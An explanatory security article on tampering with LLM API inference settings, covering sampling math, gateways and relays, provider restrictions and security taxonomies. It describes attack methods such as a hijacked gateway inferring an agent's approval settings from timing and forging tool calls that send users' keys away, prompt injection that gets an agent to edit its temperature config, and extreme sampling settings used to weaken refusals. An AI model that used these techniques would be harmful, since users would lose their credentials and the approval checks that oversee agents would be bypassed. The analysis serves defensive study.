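# Parameter tampering against LLM APIs: attacks that change temperature and other inference settings

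## What a model request contains and how its settings work

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their models on their own computers. Other programs use these models through an application programming interface (API), by sending a request over the internet and receiving a response. The request contains the prompt, which is the text the model works from, and a few settings that control how the model generates its answer. For example, the temperature controls how readily the model picks unlikely tokens, and the token limit caps the length of the response. Parameter tampering is an unauthorized change to one of these settings that leaves the prompt unchanged.

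Many requests come from agents. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model asks for, such as running a command or fetching a page. A coding agent looking into a failed test might send this:

```
{
  "model": "example-model",             // which model answers
  "messages": [                         // the text the model works from
    {"role": "user", "content": "Find out why the date test fails."}
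  ],
  "tools": [                            // functions the model may ask for
    {"type": "function", "function": {"name": "run_command"}}
  ],
  "temperature": 0.2,                   // how much chance unlikely tokens get
  "top_p": 0.95,                        // how much of the probability stays in play
  "max_completion_tokens": 4096,        // the most tokens one response may use
  "stop": ["END_OF_REPORT"],            // a string that ends the response
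  "logit_bias": {"1734": -100},         // raises or lowers one token's score
  "response_format": {"type": "text"},  // free text, or JSON in a set pattern
  "reasoning_effort": "medium"          // how much the model thinks first
}
```

The notes after the double slashes are explanations and are not part of the request. The field names follow OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, which many other services imitate. Other APIs use different names for the same fields, and some lack a few of them. For example, OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its newer Responses interface, lists no field for stop sequences or logit bias.

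Messages and tool definitions are text that becomes part of the model's input. Temperature, top-p, logit bias, stop sequences and the token limit act outside the model, in the software that turns its scores into text. Logit bias adds a number to a chosen token's score before the software picks a token, so a value of −100 effectively bans it. A stop sequence ends the response where the string first appears, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, so using a very common word as the stop sequence would cut most responses short. According to the same page, 100 tokens is roughly 60 to 80 words, which limits the agent above to about 2,500 to 3,300 words per response.

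### Temperature and top-p

At each step the model assigns a raw score, or logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then scores candidates for the next position. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. The odds of a token with score z_1 against one with score z_2 are exp((z_1 − z_2) / T) to 1, so lowering the temperature favors the higher-scoring token more strongly, and raising it brings the odds closer to even.

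Take two options whose scores differ by 3. The less likely one has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(3/T)):

| Temperature | Odds against the less likely option | Its probability | With top-p at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 3.3 million to 1 | 0.00003% | removed |
| 1 | about 20 to 1 | 4.7% | removed |
| 1.7 | about 5.8 to 1 | 14.6% | kept |
| 2 | about 4.5 to 1 | 18.2% | kept |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.7 roughly triples the chance of picking the weaker option at a single step, and a response consists of many steps. If an answer contained 20 independent choices like this, the chance of at least one weaker pick would be about 62% at a temperature of 1 and 96% at 1.7. At 0.2, it would be around six in a million. Real choices depend on one another, so these figures show only the direction and rough size of the effect.

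A two-option example also understates the effect of temperature on a full vocabulary. Suppose one good token scores 15 points above each of 50,000 poor ones. At a temperature of 1, the poor tokens share about 1.5% of the probability. At 1.7 they share 88%, because each gains a little and there are so many. This is why text tends to become incoherent at high temperatures rather than gradually more varied.

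At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score instead. Google Cloud notes that small variations between runs are still possible.

Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, limits which tokens can be drawn. The software ranks the tokens from most to least probable, selects them in that order until their probabilities sum to p, and discards the rest before the draw. In Google Cloud's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, the software keeps A and B, whose probabilities sum to 0.5, and discards C.

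The last column of the table applies the same rule to the two options. At a temperature of 1, the stronger option has 95.3% of the probability, which exceeds 0.95, so the weaker one falls from 4.7% to zero. At 1.7, the stronger option has only 85.4%, so the weaker one can be chosen again. Someone who raised the temperature could therefore undo part of top-p's protection without changing top-p.

That result depends on the software applying the temperature before making the top-p cut, as the table assumes. In Google Cloud's description, the cut seems to come first, and temperature then affects the choice among the remaining options. In that order, a top-p of 0.95 would remove the weaker option at any temperature. The two settings overlap enough that OpenAI recommends changing only one of them.

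### The agent loop and the path of a request

An agent works in a loop, which starts when it sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model may answer with a tool call, structured output that names a function and its arguments, such as a command that runs a failing test. The agent runs the command, adds the call and its result to the messages, and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call.

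Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* asks developers to return exactly one result for each tool call, with the same name and identifier, and warns that a mismatch usually produces an empty response. The agent must also pass back the full conversation unmodified to keep the model's earlier reasoning available to it.

An agent that sends one request per step makes thirty requests in a thirty-step job, and each request includes its own copy of the settings. The messages grow with each step, but the settings normally stay as they are in the agent's configuration, so changing one line there affects every step.

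Some providers now check that nobody has altered the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes a "prefix check". If the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools or the earlier messages have changed, the API returns an error when the agent sends back the reasoning that followed them. Anthropic does not list effort or the token limit among the items checked.

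The settings start in a configuration file or in the agent's code. The sample file in MITRE's *CWE-1434*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, contains little more than a model name, a context size, a token limit and a temperature. The agent reads the file, builds the request and, in the simplest arrangement, sends it straight to the provider, whose servers check the fields and run the model.

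Often a router, gateway or relay sits between the client and the provider and forwards requests to one or more providers. Companies use these intermediaries to reach many models through one interface, track spending or apply their own rules. In a sample configuration from LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, the gateway holds the provider's address and access key. The client sends its request to the gateway with a separate key, and the gateway calls the provider.

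TLS, the encryption used for web traffic, protects one connection at a time. When an agent connects directly to a provider, nobody on the network between them can read or alter the request. With an intermediary, there are two connections. The intermediary decrypts the request from the first, handles it as plain text, and encrypts it again for the second. Intermediaries attract attackers because a request can be changed there while both connections remain secure, and TLS gives neither the agent nor the provider a way to compare what was sent with what arrived.

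These services are also designed to read and rewrite requests. One of them, Google Cloud's Agent Gateway, has a policy engine that reads the request and response formats of Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and others to judge an agent's tool calls, according to an October 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Routers routinely translate settings. Since 22 June 2026, OpenRouter has converted its own reasoning-effort field into Anthropic's equivalent for Claude 4.6 and newer models; before that date it ignored the field. A customer already sending "low" or "high" could have seen the model's behaviour change that day without editing anything.

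### Which settings current models accept

Attackers have had less room to tamper with the best-known settings since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, was an early example. MrJarnould reported in *CLI erroneously sends unsupported parameters (temperature/top_p) to the o3-mini model* that OpenAI's own command-line tool sent temperature and top_p by default and got an error unless the user set both to 1.

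Anthropic restricts these settings the most. Developers who use Claude Fable 5.2 should leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (a setting that keeps only the k likeliest tokens), and Anthropic warns that some values return a 400 error, the standard web code for a request the server will not process. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives the exact bounds for Claude Fable 5, which launched in June 2026. Temperature must be 1.0 or omitted, and top-p must be at least 0.99 and below 1.0, or omitted, so a tamperer can do almost nothing within those bounds.

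The effect of changing a setting can depend on the route a request takes. Anthropic's newest models return an error when a request sent directly to them contains an unsupported temperature. OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so an unsupported temperature sent that way has no effect and produces no error.

Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in the Gemini API on 21 July 2026, according to its changelog (Google, 2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released the same day, ignore custom values for all three instead of rejecting them. They do return an error for the frequency and presence penalties, two settings that discourage repetition. Google Cloud lists both changes as potentially breaking. Schmalbach points out in a blog post that a request can stay valid while the application loses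 a control it relied on.

Since 8 October 2026, Google has routed Gemini API requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the temperature setting. If an older program still requests Gemini 3.5 Flash with a temperature of 0.2, that setting now has no effect. The Gemini 4 models came out in October and November, and their release notes do not mention temperature.

OpenAI still documents a temperature between 0 and 2 and a top-p between 0 and 1, but doesn't note which models don't support them. mixaill76's *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, a third-party summary last checked in March 2026, lists temperature as unsupported on o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.

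Later models seem to accept a temperature setting only under certain conditions. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that a growing number of reasoning models accept temperature and top-p when the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature in a request that omits effort, and GPT-5.5 does not, because their default effort settings differ. If that is right, an attacker who set effort to "none" would turn off the model's reasoning and also be able to change temperature and top-p. OpenAI's sample response for GPT-6.2 Astra shows temperature and top-p at 1.0, but this does not settle whether the model would accept any other value.

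For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the server's operator decides what the server accepts. Common server software supports the full range of sampling settings.

The settings that remain on the closed models mostly control how much work the model does. Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels, and its thinking cannot be switched off. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen have four thinking levels, from low to extra high. According to Google Cloud's documentation, requesting the older "minimal" level or setting a numeric thinking budget returns an error. The level affects how an agent behaves as well as how fast it runs. Google advises developers who see too many tool calls to lower the thinking level, since higher levels encourage the model to use tools "to explore and verify". An attacker who quietly lowers the level could therefore cause an agent to do less checking.

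The token limit is also easier to set too low now, because thinking counts towards it at all three companies. Anthropic warns that a low limit on Claude Fable 5.2 can run out after the thinking, before the answer begins. Callers can still partly control tool use. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that force a tool call but accepts an instruction to use no tools. OpenAI lets callers cap the number of calls to its built-in tools, and its API ignores any attempted calls beyond the cap.

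Omitting a setting can also change how a model runs. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort, and Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high. If a developer switches from one to the other without specifying an effort level, the request still succeeds, and Anthropic says the difference "shows up only as different cost, latency, and results".

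## What counts as parameter tampering

A change counts as parameter tampering if it meets three conditions:

- The value that changes is an inference setting: a value beside the prompt, in the request or in a configuration file, that governs how the model generates its output.
- The person who changes it has no authority to do so.
- The text of the prompt stays the same.

The term covers only changes to inference settings, so it excludes other interference with a request, such as stealing an access key or forging an answer. The word "parameter" can mislead, because in machine learning it usually means a number inside a model that training adjusts. Some attacks corrupt those numbers by flipping bits in a computer's memory, but parameter tampering leaves the model unchanged.

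Authority matters because legitimate changes to settings are common and look just like hostile ones. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined companies that host two open-weight models and sell access through OpenRouter. These hosts choose their own temperatures, cutoffs and penalties, usually without documenting them. In a 20-prompt test, six of 36 endpoints (the addresses at which hosts serve a model) showed no sign of applying the temperature they received. One model's developer applied a presence penalty of about 1.5 on its own endpoint.

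Whoever runs an application has authority over its settings and can share that authority with colleagues, users or an intermediary. A host can choose the default temperature for customers who don't send one. Overriding a temperature that a customer sent is harder to justify, unless the host gives notice. LiveKit, which passes requests to many models, discloses in its documentation that it silently ignores settings a model does not support and strips those that reasoning models do not accept. A customer who uses the service on those terms has accepted the change.

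Permission to read a request does not include permission to alter it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewriting the Response Path* that users let a relay read their traffic so that it can forward it, but do not agree to changes in what their agent executes. The same reasoning applies to inference settings such as temperature.

An attack counts as parameter tampering only if the prompt stays the same, including the system prompt, earlier messages and tool definitions. This condition matters to defenders because a content filter inspects text, and changing the temperature from 0.2 to 1.7 leaves the text unchanged. If the attacker also adds an instruction to the prompt, the filter has new text to inspect.

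The change must be deliberate, so a bug that drops a setting doesn't count. The motive doesn't matter, and the change doesn't have to cause any damage.

### The older web attack

The term "parameter tampering" comes from web security. On 1 February 2000, ISS X-Force, the research team of Internet Security Systems, published *Form Tampering Vulnerabilities in Several Web-Based Shopping Cart Applications*, an alert about eleven programs for online shops. The programs kept an item's price in a hidden field, which the browser does not display but sends back with the order. A customer could save the page, edit the price and order at the new one. Shops that put the price in a link had the same problem. Eight of the eleven vendors had changed their software by the time of the alert.

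OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, later described the general attack in *Web Parameter Tampering*. The attacker manipulates values that pass between a browser and a server, such as prices, quantities or permissions. In one example, a bank's web address contains a profile number and an amount to debit, and the attacker types in different ones. The attacker may be the user acting for their own gain or someone who intercepts another person's traffic.

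MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses lists the flaw behind these attacks as *CWE-472*, also called "Assumed-Immutable Parameter Tampering". Web applications with this flaw fail to check values they assume nobody can change. Bisht, Hinrichs and colleagues locate the failure in the server, which does not repeat the checks that the web form runs on the user's input in the browser.

Much of this also applies to model requests. The attacker again leaves the main content alone and changes a value sent with it, which the server then acts on. CGISecurity's *Parameter Manipulation* warned that SSL, the predecessor of TLS, offers no protection when an attacker alters data before it leaves the browser. TLS likewise does not prevent tampering through an agent's configuration file, because the edit is made before the request is encrypted.

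The main difference is that a shop has the true price in its own database, while a model provider has no record of the temperature a developer chose. ISS X-Force could therefore advise shop owners to compare each order with the stored price. MITRE recommends accepting only values that fit a strict specification. This would stop a temperature of 50 but not 1.7, which is within OpenAI's range and which some callers want.

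The victim is usually different too. In the shopping-cart attack, the customer cheats the shop. Tampering with an LLM API's parameters typically harms the customer, meaning the developer or company whose agent sent the request, so OWASP's interception case is the closer parallel.

ISS X-Force pointed to a defense against form tampering that Lincoln Stein had published in 1998. Software computes a short code from the form's data and a secret key, before and after submission, and the two codes differ if someone has edited the form. The same technique would work for model requests if the agent and the provider shared a key that the intermediary did not have.

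### Related attacks and mistakes

Five other events resemble parameter tampering, and each fails at least one of the conditions:

| Event | What changes | Why it falls outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| An operator chooses a bad setting | An inference setting | The operator has the authority |
| A caller chooses an extreme setting | An inference setting | The caller controls their own request |
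| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads | The prompt changes |
| Response rewriting | The output, after the model has produced it | No setting changes |
| Model substitution | The model that answers | No setting changes |

An operator's mistaken setting can do as much harm as an attacker's, but the remedy for mistakes is better testing, while the remedy for attacks is control over who can access the settings. MITRE lists the mistake separately, as CWE-1434.

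Callers sometimes choose extreme settings to weaken a model's refusals. *The Attack That Changes No Words*, from Failure-First, a project that studies how AI systems fail, calls this "sampling parameter manipulation". The caller attacks the provider's safety training by changing settings only in their own request.

In prompt injection, an attacker proposes a particular action by planting an instruction in something the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows it. Raising the temperature only makes unlikely actions more likely, and the attacker cannot choose which one the model takes.

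Response rewriting gives the attacker even more control. In Luo and colleagues' attack, a relay changes one field in the model's response, such as the command an agent is about to run. It then has the same model reword the surrounding text to match, at the customer's expense. In a test on real bug fixes for Django, a widely used web framework, the attack defeated a hidden security check in 69.0% of cases while the public tests still passed. On ASB, a set of agent tasks, it misdirected the agent 89.1% of the time, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection.

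An attacker who can rewrite responses can therefore do more damage that way than by changing the temperature. Parameter tampering probably makes more sense for an attacker who can reach only a configuration file, or who wants the model to write the entire response. A provider's signature on such a response would be valid because the provider's model wrote it.

Model substitution means secretly serving a different model from the one the customer pays for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives two examples of substitution, in which a provider saves on computing by replacing Llama-3.1-405B with the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B or with a compressed version.

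Mei and colleagues found that substituting a different model and changing the settings leave different statistical traces. Their method scores each response by how surprising its tokens are under the model the customer asked for. A different temperature shifts the scores of the whole batch, while a substitute that answers one request in ten produces a few outliers. The method first estimates a single temperature for the batch and removes its effect, then counts the outliers. For honest traffic from one model at a requested temperature of 0.5, the estimate averaged 0.498. An auditor could use that estimate to notice a changed temperature, but the method treats such changes as legitimate, so an endpoint with an altered temperature can still pass the audit.

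### Hard cases

**An application that forwards its user's temperature.** Suppose a writing application has a "creativity" slider and sends the user's choice to the provider as the temperature. Moving the slider is not tampering, because the developer has given users authority over the setting. But if the developer fixes the temperature at 0.2 in a hidden field, and a user changes it to 1.7 before asking an ordinary question, that is parameter tampering. It closely matches the shopping-cart attack and has the same remedy. The developer knows the right value and can set it on the application's own server, where the user can't change it.

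A router that lowers the token limit to save money is tampering unless the customer has agreed to it, for instance by accepting terms that mention a cap. The customer may notice the cutoff, because a response that hits the limit carries the stop reason "max_tokens", according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, which advises retrying with a higher limit. But a router that caps every request would cut off the retry too, and it could also rewrite the stop reason.

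Customers rarely have the evidence to apply that verdict to a real router. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Some of the test requests carried a setting that forbids tool calls. Four relays still returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one service, while the official APIs returned none. The relays might have changed the setting, the model behind them might have failed to follow it, or a translation between formats might have produced the calls. In a repeat test 11 to 18 days later, no relay returned a tool call.

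Parameter tampering includes changes to settings that an attacker causes by deceiving an agent. For example, an attacker might use prompt injection, planting an instruction on a web page that tells a coding agent to raise the temperature in its configuration file. If the agent reads the page and obeys, the change is tampering. The agent has permission to edit the file, but the attacker does not, and tricking the agent does not give the attacker permission. Security researchers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy.

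The planted text is part of the session in which the agent made the edit. A later session can start with a clean prompt and still use the attacker's temperature, so it meets the condition that the prompt stays the same. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* notes that changes to configuration files outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares them.

**Altering the model name** is model substitution rather than parameter tampering. The name is sent alongside the prompt, but it selects which model answers, whereas an inference setting controls how a given model generates. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signed records of requests and responses, also lists silently rewriting a request and misrepresenting the model as separate possible actions by an intermediary. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reserves "substitution" for replacing the model on every request and calls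 partial replacement "dilution". Either can result from a configuration error or from deceit.

Parameter tampering is easier to define than to distinguish from model swapping in a relay's responses. Wu and colleagues compared the 20 relays' answers to factual and reasoning questions with official answers, and flagged nine relays for differences in the first round. They could not tell whether those relays had swapped the model, since changed settings or added instructions might cause the same differences. Changing the model name can also change a setting indirectly, because default effort levels differ between models.

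**An altered output schema.** A schema sets the form of a response, such as a JSON object with a name and a date. It resembles an inference setting because the software enforces it by ruling out any token that would break the pattern, much as a logit bias of −100 rules out a single token. But a schema also contains words, including field names and lists of permitted values, and these can reach the model. Anthropic, for example, automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format to Claude.

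Altering a schema sent to Claude is therefore not parameter tampering, because it changes the model's input text. A filter can inspect the words in the schema, and the added prompt raises the input token count, while a changed temperature leaves neither trace. Altering the schema would count as parameter tampering if the server used it only to exclude tokens and showed the model none of it. Schemas still need their own protection. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates the prompt, or "data plane", from the output format, or "control plane", and shows that an attacker can use the format to get around a model's safety training.

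An attacker can alter the tokenizer file, which contains the list that turns a model's numbered tokens back into text. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a demonstration for the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed one entry in that list at a time and left the model's weights alone. One change sent every web address the model wrote through a server under the attacker's control. Another turned a command that lists files into one that deletes a file. A third added a second tool call to each one the model made, and one version of this change sent the user's access keys to the attacker.

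Altering a tokenizer file is not parameter tampering, because the file is not an inference setting. The altered entry changes the text a token produces, not how the software chooses the token. The attack is closer to response rewriting and gives the attacker similar precision. It threatens people who run downloaded models, including models fine-tuned from a compromised original, because fine-tuning does not rebuild the token list.

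Downloaded models often come with another small file that holds default generation settings, including the temperature. An intruder who raised the temperature there would meet all three conditions. Divyanshu observes that security checks on downloaded models tend to look for malicious code, leaked secrets and altered weights, and such checks could miss a change to either file.

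## How security organisations classify it

Security organizations publish catalogues that give flaws and attacks common names, and several of these have an entry that covers part of parameter tampering. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains some of the most widely used catalogues, has one entry for badly chosen inference settings and another for attackers who edit an agent's configuration. Two smaller projects list changing the settings as a way to get harmful answers from a model. The entries differ in who makes the change and who is harmed by it.

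### Badly chosen settings as a flaw in a product

MITRE's CWE catalogue describes types of software flaw, while its companion catalogue, CVE, records individual flaws found in particular products. A CWE entry can therefore exist before anyone has found a real case of the flaw it describes.

CWE-1434 is titled "Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters". It applies to a product whose settings "produce an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". Lily Wong of MITRE submitted the idea in June 2024, an AI working group refined it between February and August 2025, and MITRE published it on 9 September 2025.

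Under this definition, a temperature setting is a weakness only if the product makes too many errors with it, and MITRE doesn't say how many is too many. In its example, a coding assistant runs at a temperature of 1.5 rather than its default of 1, which makes it more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist. MITRE suggests 0.2, but warns that a very low temperature can make the model worse at unusual problems and that only testing can find the best value.

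In that example, the attacker acts after the developer has chosen 1.5, publishing a malicious package under a name the model tends to invent. MITRE says the weakness can arise when a model is trained without enough validation, adjusted during deployment without enough testing, or updated without a fresh evaluation. All three are ordinary work by people with authority over the product. MITRE recommends testing, feedback and documentation, none of which restricts who can change a setting.

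CWE-1434 could describe the state of a product after an attacker has tampered with its inference settings. The flaw that let the attacker change them would need another entry, such as CWE-472, which covers values that a program wrongly assumes nobody can change. MITRE doesn't link the two entries. It files CWE-1434 under "Expected Behavior Violation" and "Improper Initialization", which covers software that starts with the wrong values.

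The entry is also unclear about which settings it covers. MITRE writes that inference parameters affect a model's learning rate and that bad values can stop training from converging. But the learning rate is a training setting that controls how much a model changes at each step, and training is finished before anyone sends the model a request.

MITRE found "no clear observed examples in CVE" when it published CWE-1434, and the entry still carried that note in October 2026. MITRE suggests that the flaw may be under-reported, because a report might describe only the damage, such as an attacker running code on someone's computer, and leave out the setting that contributed to it. Outside researchers may also be unable to see a product's settings. Both explanations are plausible, but so is the simpler one that few such vulnerabilities exist.

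HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub* lists four CVE entries for Mistral Vibe, a coding agent. In each case, the agent could run commands or read files without the approval its user would expect. A vendor can fix such a flaw by correcting the faulty check. An "unacceptably high" error rate is harder to report as a vulnerability because the vendor and the researcher may disagree about what is acceptable.

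### Edited configuration as an attack

MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, of what attackers do to AI systems. The July 2026 version of *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics, which are goals such as gaining access or stealing data, and techniques for achieving them.

The technique closest to parameter tampering is AML.T0081, "Modify AI Agent Configuration". It is one of 14 techniques and subtechniques that Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, developed with MITRE. The attacker edits the files that control an agent. MITRE's examples of what might change include the system prompt, the agent's knowledge sources and the settings of connected tools. MITRE also describes attackers switching off a control that makes the agent wait for a person's approval.

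Raising the temperature in such a file modifies the agent's configuration, so it fits the technique's name. But the technique's examples differ from this, because editing a system prompt or a tool's address lets an attacker choose what the agent will do or where its data will go.

MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* entry, which describes attackers obtaining an agent's configuration files to study them, comes slightly closer to covering inference settings. It lists "behavioral settings" among the files' contents, along with tools, credentials and system prompts. That phrase could include temperature, but it could equally mean how often an agent asks for permission.

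AML.T0081 does not cover changes made in transit. If a gateway replaces a temperature of 0.2 with 1.7 in every request, the agent's configuration still contains 0.2, so a defender who checks the agent's files for unauthorized edits will find none.

The technique also lacks a worked-out set of defenses. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive methods, links attacks to defenses through "artifacts", meaning the files, connections and other digital objects involved in an attack. MITRE has not yet defined any artifacts for AML.T0081 and invites contributions.

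Other organizations use broader or more ambiguous terms. RAND's *Model Manipulation* category covers attacks that alter, replace or steal a trained model. RAND includes the model's configuration and the environment it runs in, so the category could cover an intruder changing the default temperature supplied with a downloaded model. However, the category is mainly about malicious behavior built into the model itself.

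The security company Sophos uses STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types, including tampering. Its table in *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists "hyperparameter tampering" alongside dataset poisoning. Engineers usually use "hyperparameter" for a setting that governs training, and Sophos seems to mean the same, since dataset poisoning also targets training. But MITRE calls temperature a hyperparameter in CWE-1434, so security teams could read the label differently.

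In *Parameter Tuning*, FINOS, a nonprofit that develops open-source standards for the financial industry, treats temperature as a feature of an AI service. It links both temperature and the limit on response length to the threat of unreliable output. Like CWE-1434, this classification focuses on the quality of the answers and leaves open whether anyone interfered with the settings.

### Changed settings as a way around refusals

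The entry with the most similar name comes from the *Adversarial AI Threat Modeling Framework* (AATMF, 2026), an open catalogue of attacks on AI. The framework grew from eight tactics in 2024 to 15 tactics and 240 techniques in February 2026, according to snailsploit's *AATMF v3.1 · Volume I* (2026). Its founders, Aizen and Shemesh, say in *About · the framework & the group* (2026) that their research group, snailsploit, has no product to sell.

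One of AATMF's 240 techniques is "Parameter Manipulation", which means adjusting generation settings to make risky outputs more likely. It appears in *T5 — Model & API Exploitation*, which gives it a risk score of 180. This is in the medium band, for which AATMF recommends "scheduled remediation". Eleven of the 16 techniques in that part score higher, including bypassing authentication (230) and forcing the use of an older model (190).

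The score itself is hard to interpret, because the framework's published formula cannot produce it:

risk = (L × I × E) / 6 × (D / 6) × R × C

L, I, E, D and R stand for likelihood, impact, exploitability, detectability and recoverability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. C is a cost factor between 0.5 and 2. With every value at its maximum, the formula gives (125 / 6) × (5 / 6) × 5 × 2, or about 174. Parameter Manipulation's score of 180 is higher than that, as are the scores of 13 other techniques in *T5 — Model & API Exploitation*. The formula also can't produce a score in the "high" band, which starts at 200. Aizen and Shemesh may have used an older formula or their own judgment. The scores show roughly how they rank the attacks, but the 180 doesn't measure risk.

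The technique also differs from parameter tampering in practice. Several of AATMF's ten sample procedures for it are prompts that combine a harmful request with the name and value of a setting. Typing a temperature into a prompt does not normally change the temperature, because the model receives the number as ordinary text. These prompts test how the model responds to strange input, and a content filter can inspect them like any others.

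The attack that Failure-First calls "sampling parameter manipulation" changes the actual inference settings. The project took its temperature and top-p values from a jailbreak tool, a program for getting around a model's refusals. It then added the attack to its catalogue as a new family, numbered 36 in its article on the attack and 37 in its *Daily Paper*.

The project argues for a new family on the grounds that safety benchmarks vary the prompts but keep the sampling settings fixed. A model could therefore pass at a temperature of 0.7 and fail at 1.5 without anyone finding out. This is a good reason to test models at several temperatures, whether or not attackers tamper with other people's requests.

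The attack predates its name, and research on it predates the experiment that Failure-First's *Report 316* presents as the first empirical test of sampling settings as an attack. Promptfoo's *Decoding-Based LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a vulnerability database, summarizes this earlier research, which changed the settings of 11 open models. The model families it names, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, date from 2023. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, classifies the result as a jailbreak and recommends training models on outputs generated with varied settings.

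In all of these cases the attacker is the caller, and the provider can block the attack by rejecting or ignoring extreme values, as Anthropic and Google do for several recent models. These restrictions also protect customers whose requests someone else has altered, although those customers may not know about the change or the protection.

### Attacks from between the agent and the model

The closest research to parameter tampering in transit is *Man-in-the-Model: Hijacking Coding Agents in Transit*, which Esteban Tonglet, Divyanshu Divyanshu and Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer released on 22 October 2026. They studied what an attacker can do after taking control of a gateway or of the server that runs a model. In *A Hijacked LLM Gateway Can Turn Your Coding Agent's Own Permissions*, Smith (2026) describes two ways to gain that control. One is a malicious program that poses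 as Ollama, which people use to run models on their own computers, and passes requests on to the real Ollama. The other is a compromised gateway package, plugin or container image.

From that position, the attacker first learns what the agent can do without approval. If the result of a tool call comes back almost immediately, the agent probably ran it automatically, while a pause of several seconds suggests that a person had to approve it. In more than 4,000 recorded sessions, only 4.7% of calls to fast tools took an ambiguous length of time, compared with 25.5% of shell commands. Some agents reveal more, such as OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which includes its permission settings in every request.

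The attacker then forges tool calls that fall within those permissions. In one demonstration, a user asked an agent called Hermes to read a Python file, and the forged calls made it send the user's access keys to the attacker. In the other, Codex read the kind of file where developers store secrets, because the developer had already approved that type of command. According to Smith, the developer sees nothing unusual.

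Neither demonstration changes an inference setting. HiddenLayer defines the attack by the attacker's position, and someone in that position could change the temperature as easily as anything else in the traffic. The researchers did not need to change it, because a forged tool call let them choose exactly what the agent did.

HiddenLayer's *A Security Framework for Coding Agents and their Harnesses* (2026) argues that the main target in a coding agent is now the harness, the software around the model. It defines the harness as prompts, tools, skills, orchestration logic and MCP servers (which connect an agent to outside services). That definition doesn't include inference settings, and none of the titles of the twelve studies on HiddenLayer's research page mention them. The closest study is *Tokenizer Tampering*, which covers changes to one small file that alter a model's output.

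OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, has no entry for inference settings either. Its entry on supply-chain vulnerabilities could cover a compromised gateway, whatever the gateway changed.

Some of these organizations earn money from protecting AI systems:

| Organization | Closest entry or research | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE | CWE-1434 and AML.T0081 | None; a nonprofit |
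| Zenity | AML.T0081, with MITRE | Sells security for AI agents |
| AATMF | Parameter Manipulation | None, according to its founders |
| Failure-First | Sampling parameter manipulation | Uses its research in commercial services |
| HiddenLayer | *Man-in-the-Model* | Sells protection for coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code |
| Sophos | Hyperparameter tampering | Sells security products |

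HiddenLayer has studied gateways in detail but has concentrated on forged tool calls. Because companies that sell protection have an incentive to name new threats, this is mild evidence against the importance of parameter tampering. The same incentive could lead Failure-First to overstate its finding. It calls the finding "a genuinely novel attack surface" on a page that advertises its services, though it also states there that the result is not statistically significant.

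### The argument for a separate category

Someone who wanted a separate entry for parameter tampering could argue from four premises:

1. Some attackers can change inference settings but cannot do anything more powerful.
2. Changing the settings does real harm.
3. The change is harder to notice than other attacks that would serve the same purpose.
4. Stopping it requires defenses that the existing categories do not call for.

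The argument needs only one of premises 1 and 3, because an attacker might change a setting either because nothing better is available or because the better options are too easy to notice. It needs both premises 2 and 4, because there is nothing to prevent without harm, and a new category adds only a name if the usual defenses already work.

Premise 2 has some support. Promptfoo's entry reports large effects on older open models. The evidence for newer models is much weaker, because Failure-First's pilot covered ten scenarios and its result could be due to chance. MITRE's example of invented package names shows how a high temperature could harm an ordinary customer, but it is hypothetical. A very low token limit can clearly stop an agent from finishing its work, although that harm is also the easiest to see.

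Premise 3 holds for content filters but is less clear for people. A developer who opens a configuration file can see a temperature of 1.7 immediately, and may have an earlier version to compare it with. The developer can't see a change made in transit, but HiddenLayer's forged tool calls were also hard to see, because the agent never asked the user to approve them.

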